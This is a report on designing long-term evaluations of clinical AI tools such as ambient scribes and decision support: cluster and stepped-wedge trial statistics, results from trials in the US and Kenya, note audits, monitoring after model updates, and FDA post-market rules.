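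The designs also differ in how well they measure whether the tool's effect varies between hospitals. In a parallel cluster trial, each hospital is either with or without the tool after launch, so the trial mainly yields an average effect. Randomising clinicians within many hospitals gives a separate estimate for each hospital. A stepped wedge trial collects data from every hospital both with and without the tool, and *Analysis of cluster randomised stepped wedge trials with repeated cross-sectional samples* describes models that let the effect differ between hospitals.

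### Counting hospitals instead of notes

The number of notes or patients in a trial can be very misleading when the trial randomises hospitals. In an invented example, a hospital group wants an 80% chance of detecting a saving of 30 seconds per note, and note times have a standard deviation of 120 seconds. If every note were independent, the trial would need 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (120/30)², or about 251 notes per arm. One busy clinic could produce that many in a week.

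Notes from the same hospital resemble each other, so trial designers must multiply this number by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1) × ICC, where m is the number of notes per hospital and ICC is the intraclass correlation. Adjusting with the same formula reduced the Groningen pilot's 379 cases to the equivalent of 157. With 2,000 notes per hospital and an ICC of 0.02, the design effect is 1 + 1,999 × 0.02 = 40.98. The trial therefore needs about 10,290 notes per arm, which means six hospitals in each.

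Even an ICC of 0.02 means that average note times vary between hospitals with a standard deviation of 17 seconds. The averages at two hospitals that had never used a scribe would differ by 30 seconds or more about one time in five, and collecting more notes from those two would not change that.

| Notes per hospital | Equivalent independent notes | Hospitals needed per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 34 | 8 |
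| 200 | 40 | 7 |
| 2,000 | 49 | 6 |
| 20,000 | 50 | 6 |

Notes from a single hospital can never provide more information than 1/ICC independent notes, or 50 in this example. Increasing the sample at one hospital from 2,000 notes to 20,000 adds the equivalent of about one independent note. Seven hospitals with 200 notes each provide about as much information as six with 2,000 each, which saves a great deal of work if someone has to read the notes by hand.

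Six hospitals per arm is also slightly too few. A trial with only 12 hospitals can't estimate precisely how much hospitals vary, and the usual small-sample correction raises the requirement to seven per arm. A larger problem is that the design effect accounts for differences between hospitals in how long notes take, but not in how much the tool helps. If the true saving varies between hospitals with a standard deviation of 30 seconds, as in the most pessimistic of the earlier forecasts for the scribe pilot, the trial needs about 13 hospitals per arm before any correction.

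The design effect can be much smaller when the clusters are clinicians and the outcome depends mostly on the patient. The Kenyan trial of decision support was planned with a design effect of 1.5 and about 90 patients per clinician, which implies an ICC of about 0.006.

### When the effect changes while hospitals take turns

The standard model for a stepped-wedge trial is

Yᵢⱼₖ = μ + βⱼ + δXᵢⱼ + αᵢ + εᵢⱼₖ

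Y is the outcome for note k at hospital i in period j. μ is the average in the first period, and βⱼ is the general change since then, assumed to be the same at every hospital. αᵢ is hospital i's lasting difference from the average, and ε is the remaining variation between notes. X is 0 until the hospital gets the tool and 1 afterwards, so δ is the tool's effect.

Because δ is a single number, the model assumes that the full effect arrives in the first period and stays constant. That is a strange assumption for a tool that clinicians have to learn. Kenny, Voldal and colleagues (2021) worked out what happens when it is wrong in *Analysis of stepped wedge cluster randomized trials*. Suppose a trial has three groups of hospitals and four periods, and the tool saves nothing in a hospital's first period of use, 30 seconds per note in its second and 60 in its third.

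| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | No tool | 0 | 30 | 60 |
| Group B | No tool | No tool | 0 | 30 |
| Group C | No tool | No tool | No tool | 0 |

The average over three periods of use is 30 seconds. In period 4, however, every group has the tool, so the model has to compare group C with groups A and B, which have each become 30 seconds faster since period 3. The model attributes part of this gain to a general trend that would have sped up every group. Because group C hasn't sped up, the tool appears to have slowed it down.

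For very large hospitals, the formula from Kenny and colleagues gives the model's estimate as 1.2 times the first-period effect, plus 0.1 times the second, minus 0.3 times the third. This tool saves 0, 30 and then 60 seconds per note, so the estimate is 0 + 3 − 18 = −15, a loss of 15 seconds per note, although the tool never slowed anyone down. If a tool instead saves 60 seconds at first, then 30, then nothing, the true average is still 30 seconds, but the estimate is 72 + 3 − 0 = 75 seconds, more than the tool saved in any period. A hospital relying on these estimates would choose the tool whose benefit disappears over the one whose benefit grows.

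The weight on the longest exposure is always negative in this model unless hospitals have no lasting differences. The problem also arises with real data. Kenny's group reanalysed an Australian trial that withdrew weekend health services from 12 hospital wards and found evidence that the effect grew substantially from the third period onwards. A staggered difference-in-differences analysis with a single effect term can go wrong in the same way, because it also compares later adopters with earlier ones.

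The remedy is to replace δ with a separate effect for each period of exposure time, the time since a hospital started using the tool. In the example, group C is still without the tool in period 3, so comparing it with B and A gives the first two effects. Group C's change in period 4, minus the first-period effect, gives the general trend. Subtracting that trend from group A's result gives the third effect. The model recovers 0, 30 and 60. But every hospital has the tool by period 4, so the 60 has to be worked out from earlier estimates instead of by comparison with an untreated hospital, and it is right only if the effect follows the same course in every group.

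Kenny, Voldal and colleagues (2026) found in *Factors affecting power in stepped wedge trials when the treatment effect varies* that this flexibility commonly requires 1.5 to 3 times the sample, and sometimes far more. In one eight-step design, estimating the effect in the first period of use required six people per cluster in each period, while estimating it in the sixth required 36. Extra periods before the first launch often improve the estimate of the average effect, but collecting more data after the last group has started hardly helps. For long-term effects, they suggest considering a parallel trial.

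In *Assessing exposure‐time treatment effect heterogeneity in stepped‐wedge cluster randomized trials*, Maleyeff, Li and colleagues (2023) offer a compromise that treats the effects at different exposure times as random variations around an average, which pools information across those times. This may make the estimates more precise, but it can't make up for a missing control group. In *Which Small-Sample Correction Should Be Used When Analyzing Stepped-Wedge Designs*, Ouyang, Taljaard and colleagues (2026) ran simulations in which the standard errors for the longest exposure were unstable under every method they tried.

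AI tools bring a further difficulty, because suppliers update them. Learning depends on how long a hospital has used the tool, but an update reaches every hospital on the same date. *Analysis of Stepped‐Wedge Cluster Randomized Trials When Treatment Effects Vary* (Lee, Turner and Kenny, 2025) shows that a model can produce an estimate with the wrong sign if it assumes the effect varies with exposure time when it really varies with calendar time, or the reverse. The paper does not cover effects that vary with both, which are probably normal for a language-model tool. A parallel trial, where all the treated hospitals start together, cannot separate learning from updates either, but the difference between the arms in month 12 is still a fair estimate of the tool's effect by then.

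### Two randomised trials of scribes

The two-month UCLA trial divided 238 physicians from 14 specialties equally between DAX, Nabla and no scribe. Its randomisation method kept the groups similar in earlier note time, burnout and clinic days per week. According to *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Nabla cut time per note by 9.5% relative to the control group (95% interval 1.8% to 17.2%), while DAX made no clear difference. Work exhaustion scores, on a scale from 0 to 4, fell by 0.32 points with DAX and 0.23 with Nabla, though the interval for Nabla just included no change.

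Physicians used Nabla in 29.5% of visits and DAX in 33.5%, so both averages include many visits in which the scribe was off. Use might well have risen later, as it did at Inova, and the savings might have risen with it. The trial could have tested this with its existing randomised control group, but it ended in early January.

The second trial ran for 24 weeks at UW Health, a health system with clinics in Wisconsin and Illinois. It randomised 66 practitioners individually to three waves that started using Abridge's scribe at different times. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports that exhaustion and disengagement fell by 0.44 points on a five-point scale (0.25 to 0.62). Professional fulfilment rose by 0.14 points (0.004 to 0.28), which the researchers did not count as significant even though the interval excludes zero. Afshar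 and Baumann (2026), in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, explain that the trial split the usual 5% error rate between its two main outcomes, and the P value of 0.04 missed the stricter threshold.

Practitioners also spent about 22 fewer minutes a day (0.36 hours) on notes. UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being* reports a 30-minute reduction in documentation time, but that figure matches the estimate for work outside working hours. Without the top 3% of observations, that estimate fell from 0.50 hours to 0.19 and was no longer significant.

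The trial retained its participants well, and they completed 99.7% of their surveys. But it recruited people willing to use the scribe, and they knew whether they had it. Someone waiting for a promised tool may report more exhaustion partly because of the wait.

The timing is more of a problem. Three waves over 24 weeks implies four six-week periods, the same layout as groups A, B and C above. Everyone had the scribe in the last period, but only the 22 practitioners in the first wave had used it for more than 12 weeks. The main analysis also assumed that the effect did not change with length of use. Each practitioner acts as a cluster, and the researchers had planned for a correlation of 0.65 between one person's surveys. With that correlation and one survey per period, the formula from Kenny and colleagues gives weights of about 1.12, 0.13 and −0.25 to the effects in the first, second and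 third six weeks of use, so the main result mostly reflects the first six weeks.

Suppose the scribe had lowered exhaustion by 0.4 points in the first six weeks, 0.2 in the next six and nothing after that. The trial would then have reported a fall of about 0.47 points, close to the 0.44 it found. Afshar and Baumann tested whether the effect changed over time and reported a lack of variation, so a fade this steep is unlikely. But with 22 people at the longest exposure, the trial could easily have missed a milder one. Joel Gordon, UW Health's chief medical information officer, said that a trial like this "provides indisputable data", which is fair for the early weeks but a bit strong for anything later.

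UW Health then expanded access to the scribe. By January 2026, 556 practitioners had access, and they used it in 64.2% of the notes for which it was suitable, which is encouraging evidence of continued use. But no control group remained, so nobody can measure how much exhaustion the scribe still prevents.

### One tool and two studies in Kenya

Penda Health's clinics in Kenya are unusual because two studies tested almost the same tool there within six months. By then Penda had replaced the button examined in its safety review with a version that runs automatically. This version reads the clinician's entries during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician must acknowledge a red signal before continuing.

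*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a quality-improvement study that gave the AI decision-support tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each clinic. The abstract gives the number of visits as 39,849, but the two groups in the paper add up to 39,579. The randomised trial began four days after that study ended.

| | Quality-improvement study | Randomised trial |
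|---|---|---|
| Dates (2025) | 30 January to 18 April | 22 April to 16 July |
| Facilities | 15 | 16 |
| Clinicians with and without the tool | 57 and 49 | 52 and 51 |
| Main outcome | Errors that physicians found in the records | Treatment failure within 14 days |
| Rollout support | Coaching, local champions and personal scores from March | No added incentives to use the tool |
| Main result | 16.0% fewer diagnostic errors, 12.7% fewer treatment errors | Failure in 2.2% with the tool and 2.0% without, adjusted odds ratio 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |

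The two studies' results mostly agree. Both found better records, and neither showed that patients recovered more often. In the trial, experts also reviewed the records of 2,000 visits, and clinicians with the tool had 1.71 times the odds of writing an appropriate treatment plan. In the quality-improvement study, 3.8% of patients in the tool group and 4.3% of the others said eight days after the visit that they weren't feeling better. Chance could explain that gap, and only about 39% of patients answered the follow-up call.

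The trial's raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, but the adjusted odds ratio favours the tool, probably because patients were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic, Zimmerman, supplied 23% of the patients in the tool group and 9% of the control group, while another, Pipeline, supplied 2% and 13%. If failures are more common at some clinics, the raw comparison partly reflects differences between clinics. The researchers' model sensibly corrects for this, but the direction of the result depends on that correction. Randomising separately within each clinic, as the earlier study did, would have helped balance the groups.

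Rollout support may explain part of any difference between the studies. In the first month of the quality-improvement study, clinicians received training but no active coaching, and the tool reduced treatment errors by only 4.3%, with an interval from an 11.1% reduction to a 3.0% increase. A one-month pilot would have found fewer errors in history-taking and in ordering tests, but no clear reduction in diagnostic or treatment errors. When Penda's managers noticed that clinicians were ignoring many red alerts, they appointed champions, coached people individually and showed each clinician how they ranked against their colleagues. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20% in the tool group but stayed near 40% in the comparison group, whose alerts the system recorded without displaying.

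Korom and colleagues take this improvement as evidence that active support matters. It probably does, but the engineers also fixed a fault in the first month that had made the alerts arrive late, and the clinicians were getting more practice. The study can't separate these causes. The improvement is also less certain than it looks. The published intervals imply that if nothing had changed, there would still be roughly a 7% chance of a gap as large as the one between 4.3% and 12.7%. For errors in ordering tests, the effect was larger in the first month. By the end of the seven weeks of coaching, the clinicians who left the most red alerts unresolved were getting worse again.

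The trial added no such incentives, so it better shows what happens when a hospital simply switches a tool on. But its control group may have had an unusual advantage. Penda has little more than 100 clinical officers, so most clinicians in the trial had presumably been in the earlier study. If the trial assigned them to groups afresh, some control clinicians had used the tool until a few days before. Korom's team found that users learned to avoid triggering red alerts, and this learning could have carried over and shrunk the difference between the groups.

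### From fewer errors to healthier patients

Reviewers in the quality-improvement study found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. These rates follow from the published figures of a 12.7% relative reduction and one error avoided per 13.9 visits. Yet only about 2% of patients in the trial had a treatment failure, so most errors can't have led to one. Many patients in primary care have infections that clear up on their own, and an unnecessary antibiotic or a missing follow-up plan often causes no harm that a phone call two weeks later would detect.

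If one treatment error in 50 caused a failure, errors would already account for more than half of all failures, and avoiding errors in 7.2% of visits would lower the failure rate from 2.00% to about 1.86%. Researchers would need roughly 430,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop, assuming the trial's planned design effect of 1.5. The trial enrolled 9,691 because it was designed to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2% to 1%. After seeing the first results, the researchers estimated that detecting modest differences in rare events such as deaths would take more than 100,000 patients, and they decided not to extend the trial.

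Some of the avoided errors may also have been documentation errors. The reviewers saw only the clinicians' notes, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer ones (about 600 characters against 490 by the end of the study). A doctor who had always warned patients about side effects, but started recording it only because of an alert, would appear to make fewer errors without any change in care. The reviewers also often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error, but they didn't know which visits had used the tool, so their disagreement shouldn't have favoured either group. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, funded the study and selected the reviewers.

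Patients' behaviour can even make worse care look better. In the same study, 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate medicines later sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. People who leave with a prescription may feel better looked after, so a tool that stops needless prescribing could look worse on this measure.

The tool may still be useful. The trial's best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, which would be 2,000 fewer a year across Penda's 400,000 visits, and running the model cost four cents per patient. But the interval around that estimate runs from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 to one more. Confirming a fall from 2.0% to 1.5% would take about 32,000 patients, more than three times as many as the trial had.

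### A one-year trial in 24 hospitals

A regional group of hospitals that wants to buy an AI scribe could run a parallel cluster trial to test whether clinicians keep using it. Twelve hospitals, chosen at random, get the scribe at once, and 12 others wait a year. The main comparison is between the two groups in months 10 to 12. By then, clinicians in the first group will have had time to learn the tool or give up on it, and both groups will have gone through the same seasons and changes in billing rules. Managers would more readily accept a stepped wedge trial with the same 24 hospitals, but few or no hospitals would still be without the scribe by month 10.

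A trial with 24 hospitals can allow for a tool that works much better in some hospitals than in others. The earlier calculation gave 13 hospitals per arm if the time saved varies between hospitals with a standard deviation of 30 seconds. The trial can use slightly fewer if it compares each hospital's note times with its own from the year before, which are already in the logs. If hospitals' average note times have a correlation of 0.8 from one year to the next, 12 hospitals per arm give about 80% power, even after a small-sample correction. These inputs are invented, and a real trial should estimate them from the hospitals' logs before setting its size.

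The group should enter a hospital in the draw for start dates only after it has signed its contract and passed its safety and data-protection reviews. These steps held up the NHS chest-imaging programme for months. Otherwise, a hospital that drew an early start and then spent eight months on paperwork would count as treated before it had a tool to use. The drawback is that waiting hospitals have to do some of this work early, but they don't pay for licences in the meantime.

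Every eligible clinician at a hospital is included in the result, even those who never open the scribe and those who join in month seven. This avoids the problem with the heavy users in Hawaii, and it matches what the hospital pays for. New staff matter because someone has to train them after the project team leaves.

For the same reason, the project team should leave after three months. Until then, hospitals can have champions, coaching and a supplier's representative on site. From month four, they get only the support they would pay for themselves. If use then falls, the comparison in months 10 to 12 will reflect it. The Kenyan studies are hard to compare because they differed in their support as well as their outcomes. The researchers should therefore also write down in advance what support each hospital will get and for how long.

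Most of the outcome data can come from EHR logs, which keeps the cost per note close to zero. Combining logs from 24 hospitals is still a lot of work, and Afshar and Baumann say that even within one organisation it was harder than it sounds. Where experts must read the notes, a sample of about 200 per hospital is enough, because further notes from the same hospital add little. When the waiting hospitals get the scribe in month 13, the researchers can follow all the hospitals for another six months. They will have no control group by then, but they can still see whether a second set of launches, with a newer version of the software, follows the same course as the first.

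Hospitals may be unwilling to wait for a scribe, since scribes are popular and doctors at a waiting hospital may buy their own. A hospital with fewer licences than applicants can allocate them by lottery, which costs almost nothing and leaves a comparison group at least until the next budget. If a dozen hospitals did this with the same product, they would get a separate estimate for each hospital, though only for clinicians who wanted a scribe. If the region insists on launching in steps, it can ask a few hospitals to hold off until the very end. Lee, Yang and Cheung (2024), in *Inclusion of unexposed clusters improves the precision of fixed effects analysis*, found that such hospitals make a stepped wedge more precise. They would also be the only hospitals still without the tool at month 12.

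## What should a long study measure when the model keeps changing?

The year-long trial in 24 hospitals would show whether clinicians with an AI scribe still finish notes faster after ten months than clinicians without one. But faster notes could contain more errors, or the scribe could cost more than it saves, so researchers need to measure errors and costs as well as time. The supplier may also have replaced the model by month 10, so researchers need to decide before they start what they will count as the same tool.

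### Nine outcomes

| Outcome | Definition | Data source | When to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | Share of eligible clinicians, and of eligible cases, using the tool | EHR logs, staff lists | Monthly |
| Retention | Share of each month's starters still using the tool 3, 6 and 12 months later | EHR logs | Monthly |
| Errors in drafts | Share of drafts with a serious error, judged by independent reviewers | Random sample checked against recordings or records | Soon after launch, every six months, and after a model change |
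| Errors that pass review | Share of signed notes with a serious error | Signed versions of the same sample | With each draft audit |
| Total workload | All working time the tool could affect, including checking drafts and evening work | EHR logs, with some direct observation | Weekly, compared each quarter |
| Patient outcomes | Events the tool could plausibly change, such as medication errors after discharge | Records, incident reports, calls to patients | Quarterly |
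| Differences between patient groups | Gaps in use, errors and outcomes, for example by language or age | The same data, with extra cases from small groups | With each audit |
| Downtime | Working hours in which the tool fails, or is too slow or incomplete to use | System logs, help-desk records | Continuously |
| Full cost | Licences, computing, integration, training, support and audits | Invoices and staff time records | As costs arise, totalled yearly |

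Reviewers should also audit notes from the hospitals still waiting for the tool. Clinicians make mistakes without AI, so a 3% rate of serious errors with the tool could be better or worse than the rate without it.

A long study should measure total workload, because measuring only one task can miss time that moves to another. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) describes a study in which documentation time fell from 5.3 to 4.5 minutes per patient with a scribe, but after-hours time in the EHR rose.

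Averages can also hide problems that affect particular patients. Most of ChatEHR's replies at Stanford took less than 20 seconds, but those that drew on long records took up to 50, so the tool was slowest for the patients whose charts take longest to read. Audits also need to oversample small groups. If 5% of visits involve an interpreter, a random sample of 1,000 notes includes only about 50 from those visits, too few to show whether the tool makes more mistakes in them.

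### Why surveys can't replace logs

In *Subjective and Objective Impacts of Ambulatory AI Scribes*, Adler-Milstein and colleagues (2026) compared EHR time logs with physicians' ratings of a new AI scribe at the University of California, San Francisco, about 90 days after they started using it. Of the 252 physicians who answered, 86.5% thought the scribe had reduced their documentation time. Average measured time did fall, from 22.2 to 17.3 minutes per scheduled hour of clinic, but the physicians who perceived the largest savings were not reliably the ones whose time had fallen most.

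In the researchers' model, a physician whose measured time hadn't changed had a 31% chance of reporting that the scribe "significantly" decreased it. For a physician who saved 20 minutes per hour, about four times the average, the chance was only 42.5%. Each additional minute of measured time multiplied the odds of a more favourable answer by 0.975, with an interval from 0.94 to 1.01, which is compatible with no relationship or a modest one. The analysis left out the ten physicians who said the scribe increased their time, because they were too few to analyse.

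The logs aren't a perfect test of the physicians' answers either, because the study had no control group. A physician who took on more complex patients might have been right that the scribe helped, even if their documentation time rose. Still, a hospital that used this survey to decide who should see more patients would often choose physicians with no time to spare.

People can overestimate or underestimate how much time AI tools save them, so a study can't correct their estimates by assuming that they always exaggerate. Lobentanzer describes a trial in which experienced software developers took 19% longer with AI tools but afterwards believed the tools had saved them 20%. In another trial, developers finished a simple task 56% faster but estimated a gain of only about 35%. Surveys are still the right way to measure exhaustion or satisfaction, which logs don't record.

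### What voluntary feedback misses

Saint-Luc's assistant let clinicians rate each reply. In the pilot they rated 47 of 815 eligible replies (5.8%), 25 favourably and 22 unfavourably. During hospital-wide use, Griot and colleagues received 190 ratings, covering less than 1% of replies.

If 16 of the 815 pilot replies had contained a serious error, and clinicians had rated these as often as any other reply, there would have been a 39% chance that nobody rated any of the 16. If clinicians rated only 1% of replies, the chance would be 85%. Clinicians are probably more likely to report an error they notice than to rate an ordinary reply, but they can't report the errors they miss, which are the most likely to reach a patient's record.

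Users can rate a reply favourably even when it contains errors. One Saint-Luc user rated a reply positively while commenting that the assistant had not accurately transcribed the details of an eye operation. At Stanford, about 5% of ChatEHR's users gave feedback, and 72.6% of the ratings for patient-history summaries were positive. Yet when Shah and colleagues used an automated method to check 719 summaries, half contained at least two claims that the record contradicted or didn't support. Some of these errors may have been too minor to bother a clinician who found the summary useful.

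User comments are better for finding faults than for measuring how common they are. One Saint-Luc user noticed that the assistant seemed unable to access pathology reports, and the team traced an omission to pathology results that the hospital's system had indexed incorrectly. The team would need a random sample of replies to estimate how many the problem had affected.

### How many notes an audit needs

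Suppose 2% of signed notes contain a serious error soon after launch, and a hospital wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 4% a year later. At the usual 5% significance level, the number of notes it must review in each period is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.04 × 0.96) / (0.04 − 0.02)² ≈ 1,137

The 1.96 limits false alarms, and the 0.84 gives the 80% chance of detection. With only 200 notes in each period, reviewers would expect to find four errors in the first and eight in the second, and could tell the doubling from chance only about one time in five.

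If each note took 15 minutes to review, a figure invented for illustration, each audit would take about 284 hours. Detecting a larger change requires fewer notes, about 373 per period for a rise from 2% to 6%. Auditing drafts also requires fewer notes than auditing signed notes, because drafts contain more errors. Detecting a doubling from 5% to 10% takes about 432 drafts, so a hospital can check more often for a decline in the tool than for a decline in the clinicians' checking.

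The audit needs more notes in each period because notes by the same clinician resemble each other and reviewers miss errors. With an invented intraclass correlation of 0.05, it needs about 1,364 notes if it takes five from each clinician, and about 2,217 if it takes 20. If reviewers catch only half the errors, they observe rates of 1% and 2%, and the audit needs about 2,313 notes even if the notes are independent. Training reviewers well may therefore save more time than it takes.

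### Watching between audits

A hospital that audits every six months could miss a fault for most of that time. Control charts can reveal some changes sooner. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* describes charts that plot a measure over time, with limits around its normal range. A point outside the limits suggests a specific cause rather than ordinary variation, and the hospital then investigates with the model's developer, clinicians, IT staff and statisticians.

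The chart's limits have to be wider than those of an ordinary significance test because the hospital checks so often. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, repeated every week, has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Suppose reviewers read 100 random notes a week, normally find two with serious errors, and investigate if they find seven or more. False alarms would then occur about once in five years. If the true rate of serious errors jumped to 10%, the chart would probably signal within a week or two, but if the rate rose to 4%, the signal would take an average of about nine weeks. By then the reviewers would have read about 900 notes, nearly as many as in a full audit.

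Charts take much less work when they track things computers already record, such as failed requests, the length of drafts and the share signed without edits. They can also point to causes outside the model. *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* describes charts for a tool that predicts blood-culture results in emergency patients. Over 3,035 visits, the share of patients admitted to hospital fell below its lower limit because the patients had changed, while the tool's accuracy was still within its own limits.

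Logs can still miss a serious fault. Before its randomised trial, UW Health tested its scribe with 20 practitioners and simplified their note template. The change removed an automatic list of the visit's diagnoses. Afshar, Resnik and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations*, report that the accuracy of diagnosis coding fell from 79% to 35%. A manual review of 797 visits revealed the problem. In the same weeks, the team's logs showed practitioners using the scribe less and spending more time on notes, but either change could have been due to chance. After the team restored the list and retrained the practitioners, accuracy rose to 80%.

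Professional coders spent 598 hours on manual reviews at UW Health, so the team built an automated reviewer using GPT-4o. Its compliance scores had a correlation of 0.97 with the coders' scores, but it found only 66% of the diagnosis codes it should have. A reviewer like this can help show whether compliance is getting worse, but it can't certify an individual note. Its own language model may also change, so people need to recheck a sample of its decisions.

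Most monitoring charts require the hospital to choose in advance what to track. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, tested a method that repeatedly predicts how recent notes differ from earlier ones and bets play money on each prediction. Its winnings grow only if the predictions keep being right, and it raises an alarm when the winnings pass a threshold set to limit false alarms. On scribe notes from a rheumatology department, covering 60 days either side of a known model update, it detected the change faster than methods that tracked a fixed measure. The update had made drafts more concise and better organised, and clinicians restructured them less often. The method had correctly raised an alarm for an improvement, so people still had to read the notes to judge whether the change was good or bad.

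Targeted sampling directs reviewers to notes where errors are most likely or most dangerous, such as unedited drafts, notes that change a high-risk medicine, or the first notes after an update. Reviewers have to keep these notes separate when estimating the overall error rate. Suppose 10% of notes are unedited and 8% of those contain a serious error, compared with 1.33% of the rest. The overall rate is 2%. If half the sample comes from unedited notes, the raw rate is 4.7%, and a hospital that didn't adjust for this would think errors had more than doubled.

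### How long is long enough?

A study should last long enough to observe the events that could end a tool's success. Here is an invented calendar for a scribe launched at the start of March.

| Event | Date | Time needed afterwards | Earliest end of study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project team leaves | End of May | Three months without its support | August (6 months) |
| New junior doctors arrive | Start of August | Three months to learn the tool and settle into habits | October (8 months) |
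| EHR upgrade | Start of November | Two months to find and fix faults | December (10 months) |
| Winter demand | December to February | None, but the whole season counts | February (12 months) |
| Model replacement | Start of the next March | Three months for new checking habits and an audit | May (15 months) |

This study needs 15 months because the model replacement comes last. If the supplier replaced the model in October instead, 12 months would be enough. If the EHR upgrade slipped by a year, the study would need 22 months. A tool used for patients who return every six months may need longer. No single length suits every tool, so a study protocol should name the events the study must cover and a planned end date.

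Even a study that covers every type of event usually records each type only once. One smooth model replacement is weak evidence that the next will also go smoothly. If a quarter of replacements caused a serious problem, there would still be a 32% chance that four in a row caused none. Adding hospitals wouldn't help if they all received the same updates. Some monitoring therefore has to continue for as long as the hospital uses the tool.

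### Does a year-long trial test an obsolete model?

A fair objection to long trials is that the supplier may have withdrawn the tested model by the time the results appear. Researchers can deal with this in three ways, each suited to a different question.

| Approach | What it can conclude | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the version | What this version did, compared with no tool | Whether a later version does the same, and whether the hospital can manage updates |
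| Test the maintained service | What a year of access did, including updates, training and support | Which version caused a benefit or harm |
| Compare versions as they arrive | Whether each new version is better or worse than the last on the chosen measures | Whether the latest version is better than no tool, unless some clinicians still go without |

Freezing the model makes sense for a short trial, or for decision support where a small change in advice could cause harm. Over a year, it can keep improvements or safety fixes from patients. It also leaves the study with a tool that few hospitals would use, because most will accept updates.

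For a purchasing decision, it is usually better to test the maintained service, including its updates, than a single version of the model. The hospital will use several versions over time, and much of what it needs to learn, such as who keeps using the tool, how carefully they check it and what support costs, depends only partly on the version. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, a review of trial designs, makes a similar case for trials embedded in routine care, which can capture changes in both performance and how clinicians work with a tool. The results will be a better guide to the following year if the supplier keeps making similar updates. If an update lets the tool place orders, researchers should treat it as a new tool.

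A trial of the maintained service can include comparisons between versions. For every draft, the hospital records the date, model version, instructions and template. Before an update, it runs both versions on a fixed set of test cases, as Stanford does for ChatEHR's automations. Some cases should be private so that a supplier can't tune the tool to them, and reviewers should add new ones as practice changes. Fixed cases can't show how people will react to the new drafts, so if both versions are available, the hospital can also randomly assign some clinicians to each version for a few weeks.

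A chain of such comparisons becomes less certain with each update. Suppose each comparison estimates the difference in note time with a standard error of 5 seconds. After four updates, the estimated difference between the first and fifth versions has a standard error of 10 seconds, even if nothing else has changed. Researchers can measure the current effect directly if they include a group of clinicians without the tool.

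An old result still has some value after the model changes. If an AI scribe saved no time because its drafts were full of errors, a more accurate model might change the result completely, but it might not help much if clinicians insisted on rewriting every draft in their own style. Researchers should therefore report why a tool succeeded or failed as well as whether it did.

### Waiting or expanding in steps

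If a scribe would save each of 1,000 clinicians ten minutes a day, waiting a year to introduce it would lose them about 36,700 hours in total over 220 working days. Delay can also harm patients if a tool prevents treatment failures, as the one in Kenya may.

Rolling out the tool to everyone early exposes more patients to harm if it is unsafe. If the same 1,000 clinicians each write 15 notes a day and the scribe causes serious harm once in 10,000 notes, it would harm about 83 patients in the first three months. Starting with 100 clinicians would reduce that to about eight. If the hospital then expanded to 300, 600 and finally 1,000 clinicians at three-month intervals, it would still save half as much time in the first year as a full rollout would. The smaller start protects patients only if someone looks for harm before each expansion, because eight cases in 82,500 notes are easy to miss.

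This trade-off depends on the tool. Health systems can reasonably roll out an AI scribe faster than software that recommends treatment, provided someone who was in the room checks the scribe's drafts. In either case, they can use a lottery to decide who gets the tool first.

The hospital should set its stopping rules before launch, when nobody has a success to defend yet. For example, it could pause expansion if any serious harm is traced to a draft, if signed notes contain clearly more serious errors than notes written without the tool, or if total workload hasn't fallen after six months. It should also name who can return to an earlier version or switch the tool off. Checking the data four times at the usual 5% level raises the chance of a false alarm to about 13%, so early statistical checks need stricter limits. The hospital should investigate even a single serious injury without waiting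 for a statistical test.

UW Health's team had a written plan for escalating problems. The team also set a minimum level of use, 48% of eligible notes, to help allocate licences. That threshold was three standard deviations below the average for its 20 early users, so it is a practical way to notice unusually low use, but it doesn't show how much use makes a licence worthwhile.

### What regulators require after launch

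The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees software that counts as a medical device, a category that generally excludes scribes that only draft notes. For decision support, the agency's updated guidance considers whether the software supports a clinician's judgement without replacing it, and whether the clinician can independently review the basis for a recommendation, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The FDA also sometimes chooses not to enforce its device rules for low-risk tools (Bipartisan Policy Center, 2025). Many of the language-model tools that hospitals use most may therefore face no federal requirement for performance monitoring.

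In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA said manufacturers of AI tools that are medical devices should generally have a plan for monitoring performance after launch, according to HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*. The agency was still planning a final version in spring 2026, according to MedTech Dive. Manufacturers can already seek advance approval for certain future changes to their algorithms.

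In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. Its ideas include repeating benchmark tests, having clinicians review samples of output, and detecting changes that another company makes to the underlying model. The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before approval in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. This resembles staged expansion, but it would protect patients only if the monitoring happened. The paper is not binding, and Arnold & Porter note that it does not settle whether the FDA would need new legal powers. By November the agency had received more than 500 comments offering competing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

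*FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the FDA has also hired ECRI, a patient-safety organisation, to build a national system for monitoring clinical AI. The project will analyse more than 12 months of data from participating hospitals, and recruitment runs until March 2027. It should eventually help hospitals compare their results, but it adds no immediate duty to monitor.

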